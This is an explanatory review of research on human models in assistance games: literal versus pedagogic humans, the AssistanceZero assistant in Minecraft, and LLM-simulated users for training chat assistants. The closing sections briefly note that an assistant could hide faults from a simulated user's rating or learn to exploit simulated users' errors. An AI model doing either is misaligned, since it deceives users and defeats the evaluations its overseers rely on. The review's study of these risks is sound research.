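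The harm from a wrong human model depends on the kind of error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, constructed small biases in human behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward a robot infers. They also identified assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so a roughly correct model can still be useful.

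Woodward and colleagues tested a trained assistant with people in place of its simulated partner. Ten people each played 20 games of fruit collecting with the assistant and 20 without it. They averaged 3.8 alone and 4.2 with the assistant, so the training carried over to people, but the assistant and the partner it had trained with averaged 4.6. In 12 per cent of the games with people, the assistant went after the wrong fruit throughout. In the other games, the teams of people and assistants did as well as the trained pairs, so the shortfall came from the assistant sometimes inferring the wrong goal from people's behaviour.

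Developers now often use large language models to simulate users when testing AI agents. These models produce much more humanlike conversation than a Boltzmann formula does, but they make the agent's job too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulated users were more cooperative and more similar to one another than the real ones, and they showed too little frustration and ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated users, which also rated the agents more favourably than people did.

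## Do people teach, and should the robot assume so?

Simulations can show how well each robot works with each kind of simulated human, but not which kind real people resemble. A designer who doesn't know this can still ask which wrong assumption would do more harm. Milli and Dragan proved a theorem about this question and then tested it on demonstrations by real people.

### Two ways to be wrong

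In their outdoor example, a robot watches a person take the pavement and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. The robot initially considers both answers equally likely. A literal human takes the pavement half the time if grass is allowed and always if it is forbidden, so a literal robot lowers its probability that grass is allowed to 1/3. If grass were allowed, a pedagogic human would have walked on it to show this, so a pragmatic robot concludes that it is forbidden.

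A literal robot is less sure than it should be when the person is teaching, whereas a pragmatic robot may be certain and wrong when the person is literal.

The theorem compares these mistakes in any common-payoff game, meaning a game in which all players receive the same payoff. Let H₀ be the literal human, R₀ the literal robot, H₁ the pedagogic human and R₁ the pragmatic robot. If U(H, R) is the expected payoff of a pair, then

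U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. R₁ is a best response to H₁, so no other robot does better with H₁.
2. H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
3. R₀ is a best response to H₀, so no other robot does better with H₀.

A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal human. Performance here can mean the reward from a CIRL game or the probability that the robot guesses θ correctly.

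The proof assumes that each robot responds as well as possible to its model of the human, and that the pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal human would. She can be irrational in other ways, but someone who teaches badly may violate the second assumption. In the office-supply game, a person who made one of each item for too many values of θ earned about 68.1 with the literal robot, less than the 69 that a literal human earned.

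### What the ranking leaves open

The two mismatched pairs differ in the human as well as the robot, so part of the difference in their results may arise because a teacher is a better partner. A designer can choose only the robot, and needs to know how much a pragmatic robot gains with teachers and how much it loses with everyone else. The theorem does not establish which is larger.

In the block-building game, with a prior of b = 0.2 on shape A, the four payoffs in the order of the theorem are 2, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2. The pragmatic robot gains 0.4 with a teacher and loses 0.4 with a literal human, so it is the better choice if more than half of users teach. For any b below 1/3, the share of teachers at which the two robots do equally well is

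(1 − 3b) / (1 − b)

This is 14 per cent at b = 0.3 and 78 per cent at b = 0.1. When few people want shape A, a literal robot that always completes shape B is rarely wrong, and a pragmatic robot needs many teachers to make up for its misreadings of literal people.

The theorem gives a reason to prefer the literal robot if the designer knows nothing about the users. With these two kinds of human, the literal robot's worst result is U(H₀, R₀), which is at least as high as the pragmatic robot's worst result, U(H₀, R₁).

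### What people did when they had a learner

Milli and Dragan took their human data from an experiment that Ho, Littman and colleagues reported in *Showing versus Doing* (2016). Sixty people took part online, and excluding two for missing data left 29 in each of two groups. They moved a marker across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Each of the other three colours (orange, purple and cyan) could be safe or dangerous, and stepping on a dangerous tile lost the player 2 points. This gives 2³ = 8 possible reward functions, and each person played one round with each, knowing which colours were safe.

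One group earned money only for their own points. The experimenters told the other group that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would earn a bonus for that person's points on top of the money for their own.

People in the first group took efficient routes to the goal. Those with a learner visited more of the safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and often went back and forth between tiles. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the first group. The two groups scored about the same number of points, since extra steps on safe tiles did not lose them points.

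A standard IRL algorithm, which does not account for teaching, also recovered the reward function better from the teaching group's demonstrations, as the second inequality predicts.

The experiment shows that people can teach and do so when they have a financial incentive, but not that they would teach a robot without being asked. The participants had a human learner in mind and never saw how the learner responded.

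### Models of doing and showing

The human models come from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018). The literal human's policy, π_L(a | s, θ), is the usual Boltzmann rule, with 1/τ_L in place of the rationality parameter β. The pedagogic human follows the same kind of rule with a different reward:

R′ = R(s, a, s′; θ) + κ · [b′(θ) − b(θ)]

π_P(a | s, b, θ) ∝ exp(Q′(s, b, a; θ) / τ_P)

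Here b is the belief of a literal learner, b′ is that belief after the next move, Q′ is the Q-value under the new reward, and κ sets how much she cares about teaching. If later rewards are not discounted, the changes in belief add up to the learner's final belief in the true θ minus its initial belief of 1/8. So she can gain at most 7κ/8 from teaching, however many moves she makes.

Unlike the pedagogic human in a CIRL game, this teacher values a more accurate belief for its own sake.

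The literal policy depends only on the state and θ, while the pedagogic policy also depends on the learner's belief. Milli and Dragan's notation for the pedagogic policy omits the belief, although their formula for the reward includes it. This dependence on belief helps explain the loops. A person might step back onto a purple tile to show that it is safe, then walk on to the goal the next time she reaches the same square. She acts differently the second time because the learner now knows more, even though the square and θ are the same.

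In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model of people's behaviour needs the learner's belief as an input. They fitted each participant's moves with and without it. Including the belief significantly improved the fit for the teaching group (p < 10⁻³⁹) but not for the group acting for themselves (p = 0.15). A policy that depends only on the state and the reward parameter therefore describes people reasonably well when they have no learner to teach, but poorly when they do.

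### The literal robot keeps up with the teachers

Milli and Dragan gave the recorded demonstrations to a literal robot, which used π_L as its model of the human, and a pragmatic robot, which used π_P. Each robot started with a probability of 1/8 for every reward function, updated these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and then guessed the most probable reward function.

As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot learning from people in the literal group was significantly less accurate than the literal robot learning from people in the teaching group. When both robots learned from the teaching group, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, even though it should have done better.

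That difference was not statistically significant, so the data do not establish that a literal robot is better with teachers. However, the pragmatic robot's expected advantage did not appear. The conditions should have favoured it, because the participants had been told to teach and Ho and colleagues had chosen the model's parameters so that its routes resembled the participants' routes.

The pragmatic robot did beat the literal one when simulated teachers followed π_P exactly. The first inequality requires the robot to best-respond to the actual human, but the pragmatic robot best-responded only to a model of her.

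People learned slightly more from a demonstration when they were told that the demonstrator was teaching. In the 2018 study by Ho and colleagues, new participants watched the same demonstrations and judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high when the demonstration came from the teaching group, and 1.14 times as high when the experimenters told the observer that the demonstrator was trying to show which colours were safe. The 2020 analysis found no significant evidence that the benefit of being told depended on whether the demonstrator really was teaching, so the instruction may just have made observers pay closer attention.

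### Teachers who are sometimes literal

Milli and Dragan suspected that people in the teaching group did not teach all the time. They found that the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the literal group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of the teaching group. When they simulated a group in which 70 per cent of demonstrations were pedagogic and the rest literal, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

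They also tried a model in which a person switches between teaching and acting literally from one move to the next:

π_M(a | s, b, θ) = α · π_P(a | s, b, θ) + (1 − α) · π_L(a | s, θ)

For the teaching group as a whole, α = 0.5 fitted best, but even α = 0.01 and α = 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model. This is probably because a pure model can assign almost no probability to something a person does. If π_P gives a move a probability of one in a million and π_L gives it one half, a mixture with only 1 per cent of the literal model raises it to about 0.005. A few such moves can dominate the measure of fit, so the improvement at α = 0.99 is weak evidence that people were often literal.

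Individuals' values of α tended to cluster towards the two ends of the range. In simulations where everyone had α = 0.5, the pragmatic robot was right 97 per cent of the time. With the individual values, its accuracy fell to 90 per cent, because a person who is literal nearly all the time is harder for it to interpret than one who teaches half the time.

This explains only part of the result. Both versions lower the pragmatic robot's accuracy by about ten percentage points, but in the simulations it is still more accurate than the literal robot. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified, and that the literal robot copes better with these departures too.

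In an earlier experiment in the 2016 paper, people had to show which of three squares was the goal. When the goal was the lower right square, those with a learner were more likely to swerve on the way there, which the model of teaching did not predict. Ho and colleagues suggest they swerved to make their direction clearer.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan found that giving the pragmatic robot the mixture model did not improve its guesses, although that model predicts people's moves much better. They then proved that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring what a person wants.

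Their proof is a small example with nine observations, which can be restated in terms of the kitchen. Three people want a sandwich and six want soup. The robot sees what each of them prepares first and considers both recipes equally likely beforehand. The columns for the models give the probability of each action for someone who wants a sandwich, then for someone who wants soup:

| First action | People wanting a sandwich | People wanting soup | Model 1 | Model 2 |
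|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 2 | 0 | 2/3, 0 | 2/3, 0 |
| Meat | 1 | 2 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| Tomatoes | 0 | 4 | 0, 2/3 | 0, 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, and the nine actions together are four times as probable under it as under model 2. For inference, bread and tomatoes identify the recipe under either model, so only the three people who prepared meat matter. Model 1 gives each recipe a probability of 1/2 after meat. Model 2 gives soup 2/3, which is closer to the truth, because two of the three wanted soup. The probability that each model assigns to all nine true recipes is

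Model 1: (1/2)³ = 1/8

Model 2: (1/3) · (2/3)² = 4/27

and 4/27 is larger. (The published proof has a cube in place of the square, a misprint that would reverse the result.)

Model 2 does better here because its error happens to offset an error in the robot's prior, which treats the recipes as equally likely although twice as many people wanted soup. With a prior of 2/3 on soup, model 1 would do better. After meat, it would give soup a probability of 2/3, while model 2 would give it 4/5, which is too high.

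Even with a correct prior, a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse at inferring what people want. Suppose half of all people want soup, and two models both use this as their prior. People reach for the ingredient that signals their recipe 80 per cent of the time, and use their right hand 90 per cent of the time whatever they want. One model has the correct probabilities for the hand but treats the ingredient as a coin flip, and the other does the reverse. The hand model predicts behaviour better, giving what people do a typical (geometric mean) probability of 36 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the ingredient model. But it provides no information about the recipe, while the ingredient model identifies the recipe correctly 80 per cent of the time.

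A designer could instead fit the human model so that it makes the best inferences about θ. Milli and Dragan note that this is a harder optimisation problem, because it requires comparing every candidate model across all possible values of θ. This approach also needs demonstrations from people whose true preferences the designer already knows.

### A pilot study in the kitchen

The people in the grid experiment were teaching an imagined learner, but Malik and colleagues had 12 volunteers cook with a virtual robot that responded to them. The kitchen had three ingredients and between two and five possible recipes, and each meal had to be ready in two rounds. The robot moved first in each round, and the volunteer saw its move before choosing her own.

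For each number of recipes, each volunteer played once with a pragmatic robot and once with a literal robot, in an order that varied between volunteers. The experimenters told the volunteers which robot was which, describing the pragmatic robot as a "student" that expected to be taught and the literal robot as an "observer" that would learn by watching.

Across all games, the teams with the pragmatic robot succeeded somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The advantage came from the games with five recipes, where it was significant. With two, three or four recipes, the two robots did about equally well. Ten of the 12 volunteers preferred the pragmatic robot, and nine found it easier to work with.

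Many volunteers said they behaved much the same with both robots. One said she chose ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". If these reports are accurate, people taught even the robot that was not designed to expect teaching, and the pragmatic robot made better use of their signals when there were many recipes to tell apart.

The evidence is thin, however. The five-recipe comparison rests on 12 games with each robot. Ten of the 12 volunteers had a technical background, and all were between 18 and 25. The labels are a more serious problem. Calling one robot a student invites people to teach it, and may have influenced how they rated it. Malik and colleagues first call the study "very preliminary", but later say it provides strong evidence for the practical value of CIRL, which is more than a study of 12 people can support.

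The pilot and the grid data do not directly contradict each other. The kitchen game was short, with few actions and clear signals, so a volunteer could easily work out what a good teacher would do. The grid allowed many ways to teach, and the pragmatic robot had to guess which one a person was using.

### Accuracy or control

Lazarski and Fisac present their argument that a pragmatic robot gives people more control as a reply to Milli and Dragan. But Milli and Dragan measure how often a robot is right about a demonstration that is already over, while Lazarski and Fisac consider whether the person has some action available that would get her what she wants. Having such an action is more valuable to someone who plays repeatedly and can learn from bad results.

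Suppose a person plays the block game many times and wants shape A in a fifth of the rounds, and the robot starts each round with b = 0.2. With a literal robot, she earns 1.6 per round on average however she behaves. With a pragmatic robot, she averages 1.2 per round while she acts literally and 2 once she has learned to signal. If learning takes her k rounds, her total with the pragmatic robot matches her total with the literal one after 2k rounds and is higher from then on. If she never learns, her total with the pragmatic robot stays lower.

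Lazarski and Fisac's tests do not show whether people learn this, because the tests involve no human participants. The grid experiment does not show it either, because its participants got no response from the learner. The case for a literal robot is stronger when many strangers each use it once than when it works with the same person every day.

### Training people to teach

Both sides of this argument treat people's teaching ability as given, but Milli and Dragan also suggest helping people teach better, perhaps by building simpler robots that are easier to teach. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) trained the people instead. They measured which successful demonstrations led to successful robots, then used the results to guide novices visually through an augmented-reality display while they practised.

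In simulation, every demonstration completed the task, but differences in path, timing or angle of contact lowered the robot's success rate by 70 percentage points on average. In a controlled study with 20 novices, robots that learned from trained people had a success rate 63 percentage points higher at handling blocks, and 55 points higher at a longer task, than robots that learned from untrained people. The benefit remained after the guidance ended.

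These robots learned how to perform a task rather than infer a hidden preference, so the study does not test the pedagogic model. But it shows that someone can complete a task in front of a robot and still teach it badly. Training of this kind could help a robot however it interprets people, whereas making the robot pragmatic helps only if people's signals are close enough to the ones it expects.

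## Human models fitted to players and tested in Minecraft

The literal and pedagogic human models are formulas with a few adjustable parameters. A designer with recordings of people doing a task can instead train a neural network to imitate them and use it as the human policy. Laidlaw and colleagues did this for an assistance game far larger than the kitchen and grid environments, then tested the resulting assistant with real players.

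### A house that the assistant cannot see

The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with cubic blocks. The human sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant does not. The building site has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives each player more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment. A game lasts up to 1,500 steps.

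The reward parameter θ is the finished house. If d(s, θ) is the number of blocks the players still have to place or break to turn state s into that house, the reward for one step is

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

where s′ is the next state. A correct placement or removal therefore earns 1, and an incorrect one loses 1.

The houses come from an earlier project in which people built whatever house they liked. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues count fewer than 20 in earlier studies. The coordinator in the POMDP reduction would have to choose a human action for each possible goal in every round.

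### The recipe

With the human model fixed, Laidlaw and colleagues first tried to solve the resulting assistance POMDP with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy by trial and error. PPO barely worked. Most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. The shared reward also rose and fell with the human's actions, which made it hard to tell which of the assistant's actions had helped.

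Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero has to know what each move leads to and what it earns. The assistant knows neither, because the next state depends on the human's action and the reward depends on θ. A neural network therefore predicts both from the history of the game. Before each action, the assistant repeats a short simulation many times:

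1. It picks a promising action for itself, using the network's suggestions and the results of earlier simulations.
2. It draws a human action from the network's prediction of what she will do next.
3. It works out the next state and estimates the reward by averaging over the houses the network considers possible.
4. It adds both actions to the imagined history and continues from there. When it reaches a situation it has not yet examined, the network estimates the rewards still to come.

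For each location, the network predicts a probability for each block type, 11,000 numbers in all, rather than a probability for each possible house. These are enough to estimate rewards because the reward for placing or breaking a block depends only on what belongs in that location. If the network assigns a 70 per cent probability to a block being correct, placing it has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Because the network makes a new prediction of the house after each simulated human action, the search can in principle find that waiting for an informative move is worthwhile.

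Paired with a human model that imitates players, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house, while the best PPO assistant built 7 per cent. The human model alone completed 71 per cent of the house and placed or broke 200 blocks. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 80 per cent, and the human model placed or broke 158 blocks. In a smaller test, an AssistanceZero assistant without memory made no net progress on the house because it could not combine what the human had shown it at different times.

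### Eight models of a player

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight candidates for the human policy. Two learned from reward alone, by building houses without a partner. One used AlphaZero, and the other used PPO with a bonus for random variation, which makes the resulting policy approximately Boltzmann-rational.

Three models are networks trained to imitate people, using 18 recorded games in which five people built houses. They played half of the games alone and half with an experienced player who helped without seeing the blueprint. The two players could watch each other but not talk. One network learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from all 18.

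The last three models combine imitation with search, using a method called piKL. Each starts from one of the imitating networks and searches for actions that earn reward, while favouring actions to which the network assigns high probability.

| Human model | Prediction error, solo play | Prediction error, assisted play | House built after 3 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
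| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8% | 30% | 58% |
| Imitation, assisted games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10% | 40% | 71% |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Search, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25% | 66% | 82% |
| Search, assisted games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26% | 74% | 92% |
| Search, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
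| Real players | – | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The prediction error is the cross entropy, the average of −log P(a) over the actions a that people took. With natural logarithms, an error of 1.89 means the model gave those actions a geometric mean probability of 15 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent for the AlphaZero model. Guessing uniformly among 20,000 actions would give an error of about 9.9. The PPO model does worse than this because it assigns high probability to actions that people do not take. Both reward-trained models also build about three times as much as people do in the first three minutes.

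The imitating models predict people best but build too slowly. A small mistake can leave the house in a state that no recorded player faced, where the network is more likely to make another mistake. Search corrects this but makes the predictions slightly worse. The model with search closely matches human speed partly because it was tuned, using a setting that controls how far the search may depart from imitation. The model built 39 per cent of the house in three minutes at one value of this setting and 21 per cent at another. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a value in between because it kept the prediction error fairly low and matched the players' speed.

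### Players are easier to predict with memory

The paper's formal definition of the game gives the human a state-and-parameter policy, and the paper defends this choice by mistakenly claiming that some policy of this kind is always optimal. The imitating networks depart from the definition because they have a memory of the game so far. Removing that memory raised the error from 1.89 to 2.13 for solo play and from 1.99 to 2.12 for assisted play. The typical probability the networks assigned to a player's real action fell from 15 to 12 per cent for solo play and from 14 to 12 per cent for assisted play.

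Even the network without a memory received the player's previous action as well as the world state. Removing the previous action from the input of the network with memory had a larger effect, raising the error to 2.40 and 2.36. Much of what the history adds may therefore come from players continuing what they were just doing, since someone who has just placed a block in a row of bricks is likely to place the next one.

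Laidlaw and colleagues give two possible reasons why memory helps. Individual players may act on what happened earlier, or the network may use the history to infer what kind of player it is modeling, since a single model of five people has to cover different levels of skill.

Memory can improve a model's predictions in this way even if the players themselves use no memory. Suppose half of all players are quick and place a block in a certain situation with probability 0.9, while the rest are hesitant and do so with probability 0.3. A model given only the situation predicts 0.6. If the model is also given a record of this player placing a block in the same situation before, the probability that the player is quick rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the predicted probability of another block rises from 0.6 to 0.75.

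A designer would need a hidden parameter for the type of player if players merely differ from one another, or a state that records the relevant part of the past if individual players respond to it.

Neither explanation involves the robot's belief. Memory helped more in solo games, where there was no partner to inform, than in assisted games. If players used the history mainly to judge what their partner had understood, the opposite should hold. With only 18 games this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the memory found here has little to do with the theory's belief-dependent policies.

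### Which models produced good assistants

A human model that predicts well may still be a poor one to train an assistant with, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with every model, for 100 games per pair. Assistants trained with the search-based models did best overall, both in how much of the house the pair finished and in how many actions they saved the human. Assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. An assistant trained only with near-perfect builders probably infers too much from a detour or a slip.

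This result is evidence against modelling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational only in the literal form of those models, because both reward-trained models learned to build alone and the comparison includes no model of a pedagogic human.

For their remaining experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues used the search-based human model that had learned from all 18 games. It placed or broke 245 blocks when it built alone and 179 with its AssistanceZero partner. They also trained an assistant by imitation, in two stages that resemble the usual training of chatbots. A network first learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's actions without seeing the blueprint. It then learned to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recorded games. With this assistant, the human model still placed or broke 241 blocks.

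### Sixteen people and four conditions

In the study with people, 16 participants each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once each with the imitation-trained assistant, the AssistanceZero assistant and an expert human assistant. The order varied between participants to balance the effect of getting to know the house, and nobody told them which assistant they had. None of the houses had appeared in training.

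| Assistant | Helpfulness out of 5 (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Imitation-trained | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone (one-sided p < 0.05). They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it put several blocks in the wrong place and the participant broke one or two, it removed the others.

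Players can make corrections of this kind without trying to teach the assistant. Breaking a wrong block earns the player a point, so a literal human would also do it, and the assistant only has to draw the right conclusion.

The ratings show that a human model based on 18 games by five people can be good enough to train an assistant that helps other people. They do not show that the choice of human model mattered to the participants, because everyone played with the same AssistanceZero assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the eight human models only in simulation. The imitation-trained assistant is a weak baseline, since it had only nine games of expert help to copy. The researchers did not compare their method with full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply because people would have to judge single steps such as a move to the left.

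### A human who plans as if alone

The fixed human model does not send a signal more often when the assistant gets better at reading that signal. Its search also cannot find teaching behavior, because it plans as though the other player will do nothing. Unlike Lazarski and Fisac's pedagogic human, this model counts only the blocks it can place itself.

Suppose a player can add either of two correct blocks, and one of them would reveal the shape of the roof. Both earn a reward of 1, so the search does not favour the revealing block. The model will favour it only if the recorded players did.

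The models could therefore have learned teaching behavior only from the nine recorded games with a helper. Players may well have tried to make their goal clear in those games, since their human partner could not see the blueprint. They did behave somewhat differently with a partner. The network trained on assisted games predicted assisted play better than the one trained on solo games, with an error of 2.06 against 2.15. But players also have to walk around a partner and skip work that is already done, so the difference may not come from teaching.

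Planning as if alone also seems to make the model less accurate. In the table, adding search to an imitating network raised its error by 0.07 to 0.12 for solo play, but by 0.21 to 0.23 for assisted play. This is probably because real players leave some of the work to their partner, while the search assumes that nobody else will do it.

### The same recipe for chatbots

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how their method could replace RLHF for training language models. The actions would be chat messages, the state would be the conversation so far, and θ would be a written task description that only the simulated user sees. The human model would be a language model instructed to act as a person with that task, perhaps after further training on real chats. A second language model would read the task description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task.

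They expect such an assistant to ask clarifying questions, because it would be rewarded over a whole conversation and would not know the task. They also expect it to deceive less. In a version for programmers, θ could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user. The assistant would then have a reason to fix bugs the user never notices.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran an experiment very close to this sketch. They also tested with real people whether a different human model produces a better assistant, a comparison missing from the Minecraft study. The simulated user knows what it wants from the conversation and the assistant does not. After up to five exchanges, two language models, which both know the user's aim, score the assistant, and it learns from the scores by reinforcement learning. Only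 the simulated user changes between runs.

The simplest simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person who is vague at first, saves effort and makes occasional mistakes. Two variants start from a real person's opening message, and one of these also has a personality trait, such as impatience. The fourth simulated user also starts from a real opening message, but its later messages come from a model trained to imitate the users in WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT.

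Suh and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,024 tasks from real conversations, each with a checklist of about 11 requirements:

| Simulated user in training | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| None (the assistant before training) | 51.1% |
| Role-play | 53.6% |
| Role-play with real opening messages | 56.6% |
| Role-play with real opening messages and personalities | 57.7% |
| Trained on real users' messages | 61.5% |

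They then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants. For at least five turns, each person saw both replies side by side and chose the better one. People preferred the assistant trained with simple role-play over the untrained one 50.6 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the data-based user over the untrained one 58.1 per cent of the time and over the role-play one 57.3 per cent of the time.

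Real data clearly helped, but the study with people does not show how much of the benefit came from training the simulator on that data, because the data-based user also borrowed real opening messages while the simple role-play user invented its own. In the checklist test, real openings alone account for 3.0 of the 7.9 percentage points separating these two assistants. Suh and colleagues did not test the better role-play variants with people.

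As in Minecraft, the assistants differed in how well they performed with unfamiliar partners. The assistant trained with a simple role-play user scored 88.5 out of 100 with that user and 72.9 with the data-based user. The assistant trained with the data-based user scored 82.5 with that user and 88.7 with the role-play user. A larger language model made the data-based user a better training partner but did not significantly improve the role-play user.

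A later experiment found much smaller differences. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant with each of several simulated users and tested it on the same 1,024 tasks. The assistant met 28.8 per cent of the requirements before training. Afterwards it met between 39.8 per cent, with a role-play user, and 41.4 per cent, with the best data-based user, so training with any of the simulators produced nearly all of the gain. All of the simulated users began with a real opening message, which may be one reason role-play did so well. The assistant and the simulators were also smaller than those of Suh and colleagues, and no people took part in the test.

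In the best of these runs, the reward was the simulated user's own rating of each reply, from 1 to 5. Using this rating instead of a separate judge cut the computation for training by more than half, but it also removed a protection that an assistance game offers. The simulated user rates only what a user could notice, so an assistant that hid a fault could still earn a high rating, as with RLHF from people who see only part of what happened. The ratings are also only a rough match for those of real users. In 909 conversations with real people, they had a correlation of about 0.4 with the people's own ratings, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for role-play users.

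### How far simulated users are from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 simulated users with real users in customer-service tasks. On a scale from 0 to 100 for similarity to real users, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. When OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated the user, it wrote short messages in 1 per cent of its turns, compared with 29 per cent for people, and was polite in 49 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for people. The service agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users.

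Training on real conversations did not solve the problem here. UserLM-8B, one of the simulated users, was trained on WildChat, like the best training partner in the experiment by Suh and colleagues, but it scored only 62.0. It sometimes introduced itself as the service agent. A customer has to follow detailed instructions about flights or orders, which people who chat freely with ChatGPT rarely do. In a small trial, a prompt describing how real customers behave made some habits more realistic but lowered the overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

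*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated shoppers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse than they were on hard ones. The agents' success rate shifted by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the shopper. The study included people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and the simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An assistant trained with simulated users could therefore serve some groups worse than others.

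Unlike the search in the Minecraft model, simulated users in a chat respond to the assistant, because they read its messages before writing their own. But how they respond is fixed by their training data. Suh and colleagues trained theirs on conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when people were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As the new assistant learns, it steers chats into situations that don't appear in those conversations. The simulated users may then behave unrealistically, and the assistant can learn to exploit their errors.

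Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulation partway through a real conversation and continuing it for only a turn or two. The simulated user would then have fewer turns in which to drift, but the assistant might never learn to ask a clarifying question, because the benefit of asking often comes several turns later. They also suggest collecting new conversations with each improved assistant and retraining the simulated user on them. The human model could then follow people as they adapt, but this would require collecting more human data, which simulation was supposed to reduce.
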